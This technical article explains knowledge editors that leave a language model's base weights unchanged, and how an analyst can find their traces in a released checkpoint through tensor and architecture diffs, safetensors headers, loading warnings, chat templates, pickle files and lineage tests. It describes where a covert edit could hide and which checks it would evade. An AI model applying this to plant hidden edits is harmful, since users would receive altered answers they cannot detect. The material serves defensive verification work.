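# Knowledge editors that leave a language model's base weights unchanged, and the traces they leave in a released checkpoint

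## Editing a model by adding to it instead of overwriting it

Knowledge editing changes a trained language model's answers on chosen facts without retraining the whole model. Models learn facts from their training text, and some of those facts go out of date or were wrong from the start. Retraining to fix them is expensive. According to *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), training LLaMA, one of Meta's language models, took 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors and cost over $2.4 million. A knowledge editor makes a narrow correction instead. In an example from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), the editor makes the model answer "Boris Johnson" to the question "Who is the UK PM?" and leaves its answers to unrelated questions unchanged.

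Some editors overwrite part of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Others leave the original model (the base model) unchanged and attach something to it, along with a rule that determines for each input whether the attachment takes over. The difference matters to anyone who downloads a published model and wants to check that it is the model it is named as, because an attachment can change the answers without changing any of the original weights.

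### Hidden states and feed-forward layers

Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar blocks. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each block updates these vectors, and the vector at one token position after one block is called a hidden state. Hugging Face's documentation page *Llama 2* lists 32 blocks and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each for Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta.

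A block adds to the hidden state twice. Its attention part gathers information from earlier positions in the text, and its feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update at position $i$ and block $l$ as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)},$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $a$ the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the feed-forward layer. After the last block, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, call the running sum the residual stream. Its additive form is convenient for editors. Changing what one layer contributes at one position can be enough to change the answer, since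 every later block carries the change forward using its own weights as they stand.

The feed-forward layer expands the hidden state into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original size. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write it as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V.$$

Multiplying by $K$ compares the incoming vector $x$ with each row of $K$, called a "key". The function $f$ suppresses the weak matches, leaving a set of match strengths. The layer's output is the sum of the rows of the value matrix $V$, weighted by those strengths.

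Geva and colleagues tested this picture on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 keys, retrieved the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, one key responded to text ending in a range of times, and another to text about television shows. The evidence on values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the token that followed its key's top fragment in about 3.5% of cases, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still rare. In at least about 68% of examples, the layer's top prediction was not the top-ranked token of any single value. A fact seems to be stored in the sum of many rows, so it can't be found by reading the rows of a value matrix individually.

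Present-day models use a slightly larger version of the layer. *Prox* (2026) gives the form found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral, which has two expanding matrices, "up" and "gate", and a "down" matrix that projects back:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(xW_{\text{up}} \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}})\big)\,W_{\text{down}}.$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is the nonlinear function. The down matrix serves as $V$. Each of the 32 blocks in Llama 2 7B has its own down matrix, which holds 11,008 × 4,096 numbers, about 45 million.

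### Overwriting and adding

ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced along with their analysis of GPT, rewrites one value matrix in a middle layer. This can, for example, make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which spreads its changes over the value matrices of several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

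Overwriting a model's weights leaves direct evidence in them. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes the matrix after a ROME edit as $W' = W + uv^{\top}$, the original plus the product of a column vector and a row vector. Subtracting the original leaves a rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of a single row. The paper uses this regularity to identify the layer that ROME edited.

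Overwriting also risks disturbing earlier edits and everything else the model learned, because many facts depend on the same weights. In *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), ROME performed well up to 10 successive edits but had degraded by 100, while methods that froze the model's weights stayed generally stable. Later overwriting methods tolerate more edits. In *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026), AlphaEdit, which restricts its changes to directions that should leave existing knowledge unchanged, scored 0.82 on a combined measure after 2,000 edits but 0.08 after 10,000.

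Yao and colleagues divided the field into methods that modify a model's parameters and methods that preserve them, and *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) uses the same division. The best-known parameter-preserving editors are SERAC, GRACE and WISE. The label also covers methods such as IKE, which put the new fact into the prompt without changing or adding to the model.

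The extra module and its rule have to run whenever someone queries the model, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes this overhead as a drawback of all editors in this group.

### The routed form

An editor of the adding kind has two parts: an added module, which holds the edits, and a router, which decides for each input whether the module or the base weights produce the output. In general form,

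$$f_{e}(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{if } r(x) \ge \tau,\\ f_{0}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $f_0$ is the base model, $g$ gives the output when the added module is in use, $r$ is the router's score for the input $x$, and $\tau$ is a threshold. SERAC applies this rule to the whole model, so an input in scope goes to a second model. GRACE and WISE apply it inside one layer. The module supplies that layer's output, and the base model's remaining layers finish the computation.

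HoReN, the 2026 editor of Fang and colleagues, is a recent example of the form inside a layer. It keeps a list of keys, each derived from the hidden states of an edited prompt, and a trained value vector for each key. For a new prompt it proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the hidden states at the chosen layer, pools those of the last few tokens into one query vector, and scales the query to length one.
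2. It moves the query a small step toward the stored keys that it most resembles.
3. It finds the key with the largest inner product with the query, which for vectors of length one measures the angle between them.
4. If that number exceeds a threshold, it adds the matching value vector to the layer's output at the last token of the prompt. Otherwise the output stays exactly as the base model computed it.

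The small step in the procedure helps match a rephrased question to the right key. Fang and colleagues also prove that if the standard, undamped version of the step is repeated indefinitely, every query moves into the region spanned by the stored keys. Unrelated questions would then trigger edits.

The central difficulty of routing is that a router can only approximate the edit scope, which is the set of inputs whose answers an edit is meant to change. If the router's boundary is too narrow, the edit misses rephrasings, and if it is too wide, the edit changes answers that should have stayed the same. Yao and colleagues define a successful edit as one that produces the new answer inside the scope and keeps the old answer outside it. ROME's altered weights may or may not meet this definition, whereas a routed editor implements it directly, except where the router makes mistakes.

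### Reliability, generalization and locality

Researchers evaluate editors on three properties. One edit from the MEMIT paper makes a model complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball" instead of "basketball".

- **Reliability** is the share of edited prompts on which the model gives the new answer. Here the test is the sentence about Jordan itself.
- **Generalization** is the same share on paraphrases, such as "What is Michael Jordan's sport?"
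- **Locality** is the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited model's output equals the base model's. "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" should get the answer it got before. Meng and colleagues call this property specificity.

This definition measures locality against the base model's answers rather than the truth, so an edit should leave an old mistake on an unrelated question unchanged. The scope of an edit also includes questions that require a small inference, not only paraphrases. After the edit about the prime minister, Mitchell and colleagues expect the model to change its answer to "True or False: Theresa May is the UK PM".

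Fang and colleagues compared both kinds of editor on Llama 3.1 8B after 1,000 successive edits from ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions:

| Editor | Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | overwrites | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| AlphaEdit | overwrites | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GRACE | adds | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| WISE | adds | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| HoReN | adds | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

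All three editors that add to the model keep locality at 0.99 or above. They differ in how well they recognise paraphrases, which GRACE hardly does at all. Frozen weights do not guarantee locality, because an unrelated answer is preserved only if the router does not apply an edit to it. In the same experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B, the locality of WISE fell from 1.00 at 100 edits to 0.60 at 1,000, even though the base weights stayed frozen.

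Scores from different papers need to be compared with care because the models and scoring procedures vary. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, report a reliability of 0.77 and a generalization of 0.72 for their own method after 1,000 edits on Llama 2 7B. These scores are better than the figures above, which are for a different model. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) has the edited model write its answer freely and uses a second language model to judge whether the meaning is right.

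### What this means for someone checking a download

Suppose an analyst has a downloaded copy of Llama 2 7B and a trusted original. A checkpoint, the set of files in which a model is distributed, stores the weights as named arrays of numbers called tensors. The obvious test is a tensor diff, which subtracts each tensor in the original from the tensor of the same name in the download. If someone has edited the download with ROME, one of its 32 value matrices will differ. If they used an editor that adds to the model instead of overwriting weights, every base weight can match bit for bit. A test that compares only the tensors both models share will then find no difference, even though the download gives some different answers.

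Asking the model questions may not help much in finding an edit either. A good editor has high locality, meaning that the edited model and its base agree on nearly everything outside the edit scope, so a sample of general questions will probably turn up nothing. With an editor like GRACE, even a question on the right topic can miss the edit if its wording differs from the original prompt.

Most reasons for editing a model are innocent, such as correcting an outdated fact between training runs. But *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (2025) argues that the current AI ecosystem gives users no reliable information about model updates, which leaves it open to malicious ones. It calls for research on detecting edited models. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) assumes an attacker who may use ROME,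 MEMIT or WISE, and who wants the model to behave normally on unrelated questions so that nobody notices the edit.

How visible an addition is depends on what the editor saves to disk and what a comparison covers. The editor may save extra tensors, a separate file, the text of the edits, or nothing beyond the base weights if the module existed only in the memory of a running program. A tensor diff that covers only the names two checkpoints share can show no difference even when an architecture diff, which compares tensor names, shapes, configuration and model code, does show one.

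A router is a computation, so storing numbers in a file is not enough to make it run. If the usual loading software builds the standard model without the addition, the edit has no effect and the user gets the base model's answers, whatever the files contain. For an edit to work after ordinary loading, the release must include something that puts the router in place, and an analyst can look for it.

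Once an analyst finds the addition, how much of the edit they can recover depends on what was stored. They can read the new fact directly from a stored sentence. A stored vector or an altered copy of a value matrix shows that someone made an edit, but may not reveal which question it answers or what the new answer is.

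## Comparing a released checkpoint with its base model

Most open models reach their users as a folder of files on a public site, usually the Hugging Face Hub. A typical folder contains:

- weight files, which hold the tensors, and an index if the publisher has split a large model over several files
- a configuration file, `config.json`, which gives the name of the architecture and its sizes, such as the number of layers
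- tokenizer files, which map text to token numbers, and a chat template, which turns a conversation into the single string of text that the model reads
- sometimes custom model code, meaning Python files that define how the model computes its output
- sometimes adapter files, which are small sets of extra weights for other software to attach

The Python library Transformers is the usual software for loading such a folder. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a page in its documentation, distinguishes a model's architecture from its weights. Transformers first builds a model from the configuration and the model code, with random or empty weights, and then copies the stored tensors into the places with matching names. The code defines the model's operations, and the tensors supply the numbers those operations use.

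An analyst with a trusted copy of the base model can start with the easiest check, comparing the files and their hashes. The analyst can then compare the tensors' names, shapes and number formats, then their values, and finally the configuration and the code.

### Files and hashes

A hash, such as SHA-256, is a short value computed from all the bytes of a file. Two files with the same SHA-256 hash are, for practical purposes, identical. If both folders contain the same files and every hash matches, the release is the base model and the comparison can stop. Any strange answers must come from outside the folder, for instance from the program that serves the model.

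A mismatch between file hashes establishes much less than a match, because loading a model and saving it again can change every weight file without changing any weights. According to Hugging Face, the usual saving command splits a checkpoint only above 50 GB, so a 30 GB model released as three files may be saved again as one. Changing a line of metadata also changes the hash.

The list of files is useful even where the hashes are not. Any Python file, adapter folder or stray data file that the base release lacks is worth inspecting first, as is a second copy of the weights. Transformers loads safetensors weights if they are available, but another program may read an older format from the same folder. An analyst who compares only one copy has therefore not checked the weights that some users will run.

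### Names, shapes and number formats

Safetensors is a file format for tensors and little else. Hugging Face's *Safetensors* sets out its layout:

1. The first 8 bytes give the length of a header.
2. The header, written as JSON text, gives each tensor's name, number format and shape, and the start and end of its data.
3. The rest of the file is the data. The positions in the header count from the start of this part, not from the start of the file.

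The format forbids gaps in the data, so every byte of the data belongs to a listed tensor. It also forbids duplicate names, though Hugging Face cautions that some programs may not enforce this. The header can also hold free text in a metadata entry, which is worth reading even though it doesn't affect the model's calculations.

Because the header comes first, an analyst can list the tensors without downloading the weights. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* does this for GPT-2 with two small web requests, one for the header's length and one for the header itself. A model split over several files needs two requests for each file.

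In this invented example, a toy model has five tensors of 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. Someone copies the down matrix of its feed-forward layer, edits the copy and saves it in the same file under a new name. The hashes below are shortened to four characters.

| Tensor | Shape | Position of data (bytes) | Hash in base | Hash in release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `embed.weight` | 8 × 4 | 0–64 | a41c | a41c |
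| `layers.0.attn.weight` | 4 × 4 | 64–96 | 07de | 07de |
| `layers.0.mlp.up.weight` | 12 × 4 | 96–192 | c932 | c932 |
| `layers.0.mlp.down.weight` | 4 × 12 | 192–288 | 5b80 | 5b80 |
| `head.weight` | 8 × 4 | 288–352 | e61f | e61f |
| `layers.0.mlp.side.weight` | 4 × 12 | 352–448 | absent | 92a7 |

The hash of the whole file changes because the header has a new entry of about 80 bytes and the data has grown by 96 bytes. Each old tensor now begins about 80 bytes further into the file, but its bytes are unchanged, so an analyst who hashes each tensor's data separately gets the same five hashes as before. This would hold even if the saving program had put the new tensor between the old ones.

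Comparing the tensor names reveals the addition here, but a tensor diff over the shared names finds no difference. If the person had overwritten `layers.0.mlp.down.weight` instead, the names would match and one of the five hashes would differ. The new tensor has the same shape as the down matrix, which is a good reason to subtract one from the other and inspect the difference.

A checkpoint can contain extra tensors without having been edited. Some checkpoints store fixed tables beside the learned weights, and a later version of the saving software may leave them out. For GPT-NeoX-20B, Hugging Face lists about 185 million 8-bit integers beside 20.6 billion 16-bit numbers. The integers would exactly fill a 2,048 × 2,048 table in each of the model's 44 layers, which is the size of the mask that stops attention from looking ahead in the text. RoBERTa-base, a smaller model, has 514 integers of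 this sort. Two unedited copies of the same model can therefore contain different tensors, so the analyst has to find out what each extra tensor is for.

### Tensor values

If the number formats match, any difference in the tensor diff means that someone trained, edited or converted the weights.

Converting the weights to a different precision often complicates the comparison. Rounding 32-bit weights to 16 bits changes most of them slightly, so the diff shows small differences in every tensor. An edit by ROME is concentrated in one matrix, but a small edit can be hard to distinguish from rounding error. It is better to convert the trusted original in the same way and compare the two converted copies, which should match exactly if the weights were not edited.

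GGUF, the format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, packs the tensors, configuration and tokenizer into one file. According to ggml's *gguf.md*, the format's specification, the file opens with the numbers of tensors and metadata entries, followed by the metadata and then the name, shape, number format and position of each tensor. Many GGUF files are quantized, meaning that they store each weight in fewer bits, often about four. The specification therefore calls only for data "close or identical" to the original's. If the publisher has disclosed the software version and settings, an analyst can quantize the trusted original in the same way before comparing the two. Otherwise the values can be compared only approximately, but the tensor names can still be compared exactly.

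Comparing the files on disk is also safer than comparing the loaded models. Version 5 of Transformers can reshape, merge and split tensors as it loads them, so their names and shapes in memory may differ from those on disk.

### Configuration, tokenizer and chat template

`config.json` is short enough to compare line by line. Changes to the number format or the recorded software version are usually harmless. A different architecture name, a wider feed-forward layer or more layers is a change to the model, and should match the list of tensors. `auto_map` is the entry to look for, because it directs Transformers to custom model code. That code can be in a different repository on the Hub and not in the downloaded folder.

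Changes to the tokenizer can also alter a model's answers. If two words swap token IDs, the model receives one when the user types the other. The analyst can compare the two vocabularies entry by entry and run both tokenizers on a large sample of text to check that they produce the same IDs.

The chat template gets less attention than it should. It is a small program, written in the template language Jinja, that normally adds markers to each message to show whether the user or the model wrote it. But a template can also insert any text, and can do so only when a condition is met. A line that adds "The UK prime minister is Boris Johnson" whenever a message contains "prime minister" would work as a crude knowledge editor. It has a stored edit and a rule for when to apply it, much like IKE, the method that puts new facts into the prompt, with a router added. The checkpoint's tensors, architecture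 and model code would all match the base model's.

A chat template is text, so an analyst can compare it with the original model's template and read the differences. It may be stored in its own file, in the tokenizer's configuration or, in GGUF, in the metadata. The analyst can also give both models the same token IDs directly, without the template. If their answers agree on this input but differ in chat, the cause is in the template or the tokenizer.

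### Model code

Transformers includes the code for well-known architectures, so their releases contain none. To run a release's custom code, the user must load the model with `trust_remote_code=True`. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* advises this only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code they have read, since the setting runs code from the Hub on the user's machine.

Two users who download the same release can end up running different models, depending on whether they enable `trust_remote_code`. If `config.json` names a standard architecture as well as custom code, Transformers can build the standard model when the setting is off and the custom model when it is on. An analyst can run the release both ways in an isolated environment and compare the outputs.

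Custom model code is often a modified copy of a file from Transformers. A reviewer can compare the two files and read only the changed lines, but may still miss a router among them. Hugging Face also recommends pinning the exact revision of the repository, because its owner can change the code later and a review covers only the revision that the reviewer read. The Hub scans every repository for malware, but the scan probably won't flag a router that picks between two matrices, because the router opens no network connection and touches no files.

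### How an added module travels

Suppose a router replaces one layer's output with a stored vector whenever the incoming vector lies within a set radius of a stored key. A safetensors file can hold the key, the replacement vector and the radius, which are all numbers, but not the operations that check the distance against the radius and choose the output. The standard model code normally lacks those operations too.

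In some exceptions, the standard code already performs a suitable operation. Extra neurons in a feed-forward layer need only larger matrices and a larger size in the configuration, and the layer's nonlinearity can keep them inactive on most inputs. Mixture-of-experts architectures choose among several feed-forward layers for every token, so a release that uses one gets a router from the standard code. An architecture diff shows the extra neurons as new matrix shapes, and the mixture of experts as new parameter names and a different architecture.

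Otherwise the rule has to come from somewhere else, and the route it takes determines what an analyst will find.

Extra tensors in the main weight files are the easiest additions to see, but some additions are never saved there. PyTorch, the library underneath Transformers, normally saves only the state dict, its table of registered tensors, so it saves GRACE's keys and replacement values only if the programmer has registered them.

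When an editor is stored in a separate file, the main weight files and their hashes stay the same as the base model's. The extra file appears in the file list and takes effect only in software that can attach it to the model. Such software is common for standard adapters, but a research editor with its own file layout has to be released with a program or instructions for attaching it.

Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects, and PyTorch long used it by default for weights. It can store a whole model object, including lists and settings outside the state dict, and references to the classes that use them. Loading a pickle can also call functions, and Hugging Face labels the format "Unsafe, runs arbitrary code". A pickled file can therefore install a router during loading, without a separate Python file in the folder. Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default accepts only tensors and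 a few simple types from a pickle, which prevents this unless the user turns the restriction off. The analyst should examine a pickled file with a tool that lists its instructions without running them.

Custom model code can contain the rule and read the stored numbers from tensors with ordinary-looking names. These tensors load without a warning because the code declares them. A short list of numbers can be stored in the code itself, with no added tensor.

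Exported computation graph formats, such as ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel, store a model's operations along with its weights. The file therefore includes the editor's comparison and choice steps, and the model runs without its original Python code. To check such a release, an analyst can export the trusted original with the same tool and compare the two lists of operations.

### What loading software does with an addition

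The common programs respond to an unfamiliar tensor in quite different ways.

| Software | Extra tensor | Wrong shape | Missing tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| safetensors library | lists it like any other | has no expected shape to check | has no expected list to check |
| Transformers 5 | leaves it out and usually warns | stops, unless the user has overridden the check | fills the place with new numbers and warns |
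| llama.cpp's converter to GGUF | stops if it does not know the name | depends on the architecture | may produce a file that will not load |
| llama.cpp | stops if the architecture has no use for it | stops | stops if the architecture requires it |

Transformers is more lenient and loads a checkpoint with extra tensors, running the model as if they were not there. Version 5 prints a loading report, a table of every tensor name that did not match. According to its source code (Hugging Face, 2025), the report marks an extra tensor as UNEXPECTED and adds a note that the user can ignore the entry when loading from a different task or architecture, but that it is "not ok if you expect identical arch". Someone checking a copy of a known model expects an identical architecture, so the warning applies to them.

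Loading fails with an error if a tensor has the wrong shape. The user can override this with `ignore_mismatched_sizes`, which is off by default according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. When it is on, Transformers replaces the stored tensor with newly initialized values, so a successful load does not show what the stored tensor contained.

The UNEXPECTED warning is easy to dismiss because its cause is usually harmless. In the forum thread *AutoModel with ClinicalBERT gives UNEXPECTED warning*, someone replied that the warning was probably harmless because the user had loaded only part of a model and the remaining tensors belonged to its training task. The reply also mentioned the option `output_loading_info=True`, which returns the unexpected names as a list. This list is more useful to an analyst than the printed table, which merges similar names from different layers. For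 more than ten layers, the table prints only the first and last number, so an addition to all 32 layers can look the same as an addition to 11 of them.

The absence of a warning is even weaker evidence, because a model class in Transformers can have its own list of name patterns to leave out of the report. Code comments in MindNLP, a port of the library, describe the same setting. DeepSeek-V3 and some GLM-4 checkpoints include extra layers for predicting several tokens at once, and *Add Multi-Token Prediction (MTP) inference support*, a change to the Transformers code, explains that such a list had previously hidden them. This was not meant to conceal anything, since the layers had a known purpose and the library did not yet use them, but a user who relied on the loading messages would not have known they were there. The reliable list of tensors is in the files' headers.

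GGUF software is much stricter. The converter stops at any tensor name that isn't on its list of known names, except for a few tables and masks that it drops on purpose. It also checks the index against the weight files. In *Thanks, How ?*, bharatcoder describes a conversion that failed this check because two embedding tensors appeared in only one of them.

llama.cpp then makes its own check when it loads the result. It counts the tensors that the architecture has a use for and compares the total with the number in the file. In 2024 quantumalchemy, in *error loading model*, posted the message that follows a mismatch: "wrong number of tensors; expected 292, got 291". The file had one tensor more than that version of the program could place, and the program refused to load the model. Here too the cause was innocent, and other users recommended a newer version of llama.cpp.

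Conversion also removes custom model code. llama.cpp's *HOWTO-add-model.md* instructs developers to write the computation for a new architecture in llama.cpp's source. A GGUF file identifies the architecture by name but doesn't include its code, so it can't contain a router written in Python. If a GGUF file has a standard architecture and loads in an unmodified copy of llama.cpp, the operations are the standard ones. That leaves only its tensor values and metadata, including the chat template, to check.

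### Signatures and lineage tests

A release may also come with a digital signature. The publisher lists the files and their hashes and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the list is the publisher's, then recompute the hashes to check that the files have not changed since it was signed.

Whether a signature covers additions depends on who signed and which files they included. If the base model's publisher signed every file in the folder, and the checking program rejects unsigned files, nobody can add a tensor, a template or a Python file without failing the check. If the signature covers only the weight files, a new chat template passes. If a third party signed and published an edited copy, the signature is valid for that copy, including the addition. It is useful for identifying the person responsible, but it is no evidence that the model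 is unedited.

The other kind is a lineage test, which compares two models to estimate whether one descends from the other. Such tests exist mainly for ownership disputes, where someone may have taken a model, trained it further and published it under a new name.

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) compute a score from the weights alone by comparing checkpoint-specific structure across a model's blocks. On their benchmarks, which include GPT-2 models, the score perfectly separated descendants, including fine-tuned, pruned and quantized copies, from independent models. It also distinguished descendants from distilled models, which learn to imitate another model's answers without inheriting its weights. Among ten public Llama 2-type checkpoints, the test correctly identified three as related and seven as unrelated.

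Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, combine weights with behavior. They take the weights of the supposed parent, $\theta_P$, and of the supposed child, $\theta_C$, and build a third model from the difference:

$$\theta_\Delta = \theta_0 + \theta_P - \theta_C,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the parent's starting point before training. They then put probe inputs to all three models. If the child really descends from the parent, what the parent knows should equal what the child has kept plus what the third model accounts for. Shang and colleagues prove that this consistency is a necessary condition for descent.

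This test can easily miss an added module. If the base weights are intact, $\theta_P - \theta_C$ is zero for every shared tensor, and the third model is the untrained starting point. The extra tensors have no counterpart in the parent, so they do not enter the subtraction. The probes could reveal the edit only if at least one fell within the edit's scope. An intact parent with an added module is also neither of the threats that Shang and colleagues consider, which are a stolen model passed off as new and a false claim to be some model's parent.

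*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) is closer in purpose to checking a download, since it aims to help users confirm the lineage that a publisher reports. But a publisher can report the lineage truthfully and still have added an edit, because a copy of Llama 2 7B with an edit attached does descend from Llama 2 7B.

A useful lineage test has to return the same verdict even after a thief prunes, quantizes or retrains a stolen model. That tolerance makes it poor at detecting small additions to a model, and a test that scores only the base weights can't detect them at all.

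## SERAC: edits stored as text beside the model

SERAC (Semi-Parametric Editing with a Retrieval-Augmented Counterfactual Model), which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, is an early editor that adds components to a model and leaves the base weights unchanged. It stores each edit as plain text, which makes its edits unusually easy to read. Because SERAC treats the base model as a black box, it needs no access to the model's weights or hidden states.

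### Cache, classifier and counterfactual model

SERAC wraps three parts around the base model:

- The **cache** is a list of edits in text form. An entry is usually a question with its new answer, but it can also be an instruction such as "Topic: jazz Sentiment: positive".
- The **scope classifier** is a small network that takes a cached edit and a new input, and estimates the probability that the edit applies to the input.
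- The **counterfactual model** is a small language model that receives the edit and the input together and answers as if the edit were true.

For an input $x$, the classifier $g$ scores every edit in the cache. If $z^{*}$ is the edit with the highest score, the output is

$$\tilde{f}(x) = \begin{cases} h(z^{*}, x) & \text{if } g(z^{*}, x) \ge 0.5,\\ f_{0}(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the counterfactual model and $f_0$ the base model. With an empty cache, the base model answers everything.

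Suppose the cache contains "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson" and a user asks "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?"

1. The classifier scores the question against each cached edit. Say this edit gets 0.93 and the others get less.
2. Since 0.93 is above the threshold, the wrapper puts the edit's text in front of the question.
3. The counterfactual model reads the combined text and should answer "the UK". The wrapper returns this answer, and the base model's own answer plays no part.

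A simple lookup table would have returned the stored answer, "Boris Johnson", which is wrong here. If the user asks which continent Mount Whillans is on, every score should fall below 0.5, and the base model receives the question unchanged.

Mitchell and colleagues built two versions of the classifier. The faster one turns the edit and the input into separate vectors, called embeddings, and uses the negative squared distance between them as the logarithm of the probability. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a squared distance of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so each edit covers inputs whose embeddings lie within a fixed distance of its own. The slower version reads the edit and the input together. It worked better for fact-checking, where a single embedding may not preserve the difference between 105,000 deaths and 111,000.

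### Training

The two networks learn separately from a set of example edits. Each edit $z$ comes with inputs inside its scope, $x_{\text{in}}$, and usually with inputs outside it, $x_{\text{out}}$. The classifier minimizes

$$\ell_g = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log g(z, x_{\text{in}}) + \log(1 - g(z, x_{\text{out}}))\big],$$

which rewards scores near 1 for inputs in scope and near 0 for the rest. The counterfactual model minimizes

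$$\ell_h = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_h(y_{\text{in}} \mid z, x_{\text{in}})\big],$$

where $y_{\text{in}}$ is the correct answer once the edit is true. After this training, adding an edit means appending a line to the cache. Adding edits one at a time gives the same result as adding them all at once.

The editor is trained without the base model, so one trained editor can serve several models. Mitchell and colleagues attached the same editor to T5 models of different sizes, and its success on basic questions stayed above 0.99. An analyst may therefore find identical auxiliary networks alongside different base models.

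### Results

Mitchell and colleagues tested SERAC on four tasks. Edit success measures agreement with the desired behavior on in-scope inputs. Drawdown is in effect the opposite of locality, so lower drawdown is better.

| Task | Base model | Counterfactual model | Edits | Edit success | Drawdown | Best success of another editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (zsRE) | T5-large | T5-small | 10 | 0.986 | 0.009 | 0.944 |
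| Harder questions (zsRE) | T5-large | T5-small | 10 | 0.913 | 0.028 | 0.515 |
| Fact-checking (VitaminC) | BERT-base | BERT-base | 10 | 0.877 | 0.051 | 0.627 |
| Opinions in conversation | BlenderBot-90M | BlenderBot-90M | 5 | 0.991 | 0 | 0.506 |

The harder questions include true-or-false versions of an edit and unrelated questions that closely resemble it. For example, an edit about what type of submarine USS Lawrence was should not affect the answer about USS Sumner. On the basic questions, SERAC handled 75 edits with almost no loss, while two editors that overwrite weights, MEND and ENN, changed more unrelated answers than they corrected.

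These models are small by present standards. The largest, T5-large, has 770 million weights, and in two of the tasks the counterfactual model was as large as the base model. SERAC still appears in comparisons on larger models. In tests of edits written as longer texts, *ManiEdit* (2026) found that SERAC scored highest on sub-questions from one benchmark with Llama 3 8B, but scored lower than the paper's own method on those from two others.

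Most of SERAC's errors came from routing. On harder questions within an edit's scope, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time and the counterfactual model 98.7%. In fact-checking, the classifier correctly rejected only 70.6% of the difficult inputs outside an edit's scope.

Later benchmarks may not test routing. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) tried every available choice, including using the base model's answer, on each of 1,689 test questions. A perfect router scored the same as a fixed rule that always used the edit, because every question asked for the edited answer. When Singh withheld the matching edit for half of a sample, a perfect router gained 4.2 percentage points over the fixed rule. The criticism applies less to Mitchell and colleagues' tests, which include inputs outside the edits' scope. But a high score on the benchmarks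 Singh examined gives little indication of how often a cached edit would affect a neighboring question, a mistake that could expose the edit to someone testing the model.

### Traces in a release

SERAC leaves every tensor, shape and configuration entry of the base model unchanged. It adds wrapper code, the cache and two networks.

The classifier and the counterfactual model are the largest parts of SERAC. According to the appendix of Mitchell and colleagues' paper, every experiment used DistilBERT, a compact text encoder, as the classifier, with the counterfactual models listed in the table above. T5-small has about 60 million weights, BERT-base 110 million and the small BlenderBot 90 million. Together, the two networks added between 0.5 and 0.75 GB to memory use. Files of this size stand out in a file list, especially since a text encoder has no obvious purpose in the release of a single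 chat model. Each network also needs its own tokenizer, though the wrapper may download it by name instead of including it.

Mitchell and colleagues published their code, and Charles Lin, the paper's second author, put a version in a demonstration on the Hugging Face Hub. Lin's code has a custom saving function that removes the base model's tensors from the state dict. What remains is:

- the classifier's tensors, with names that begin with `classifier.`
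- the counterfactual model's tensors, with names that begin with `replacement.`
- in the embedding version, a single number called `scale`
- a copy of the base model's configuration

The configuration helps an analyst work out which model the editor was meant for. It is a Python object rather than a tensor, so safetensors can't store it as an object, and PyTorch's default restrictions on pickled files should block it from loading.

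This file doesn't contain the edits. Lin's code stores them in two ordinary Python lists, `cache_inputs` and `cache_labels`, which are not part of the state dict. An analyst who finds the file can show that someone trained an editor, but not that anyone used it to make edits. To distribute the edits, the publisher has to save the lists separately, write them into the code or pickle the whole wrapper.

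If someone saves the wrapper and base model together without the custom function, the name of every base tensor gains the prefix `model.`. A comparison by name would then make the whole model appear changed. The analyst can remove the prefix and compare the values, which should match.

### Reading back the edits

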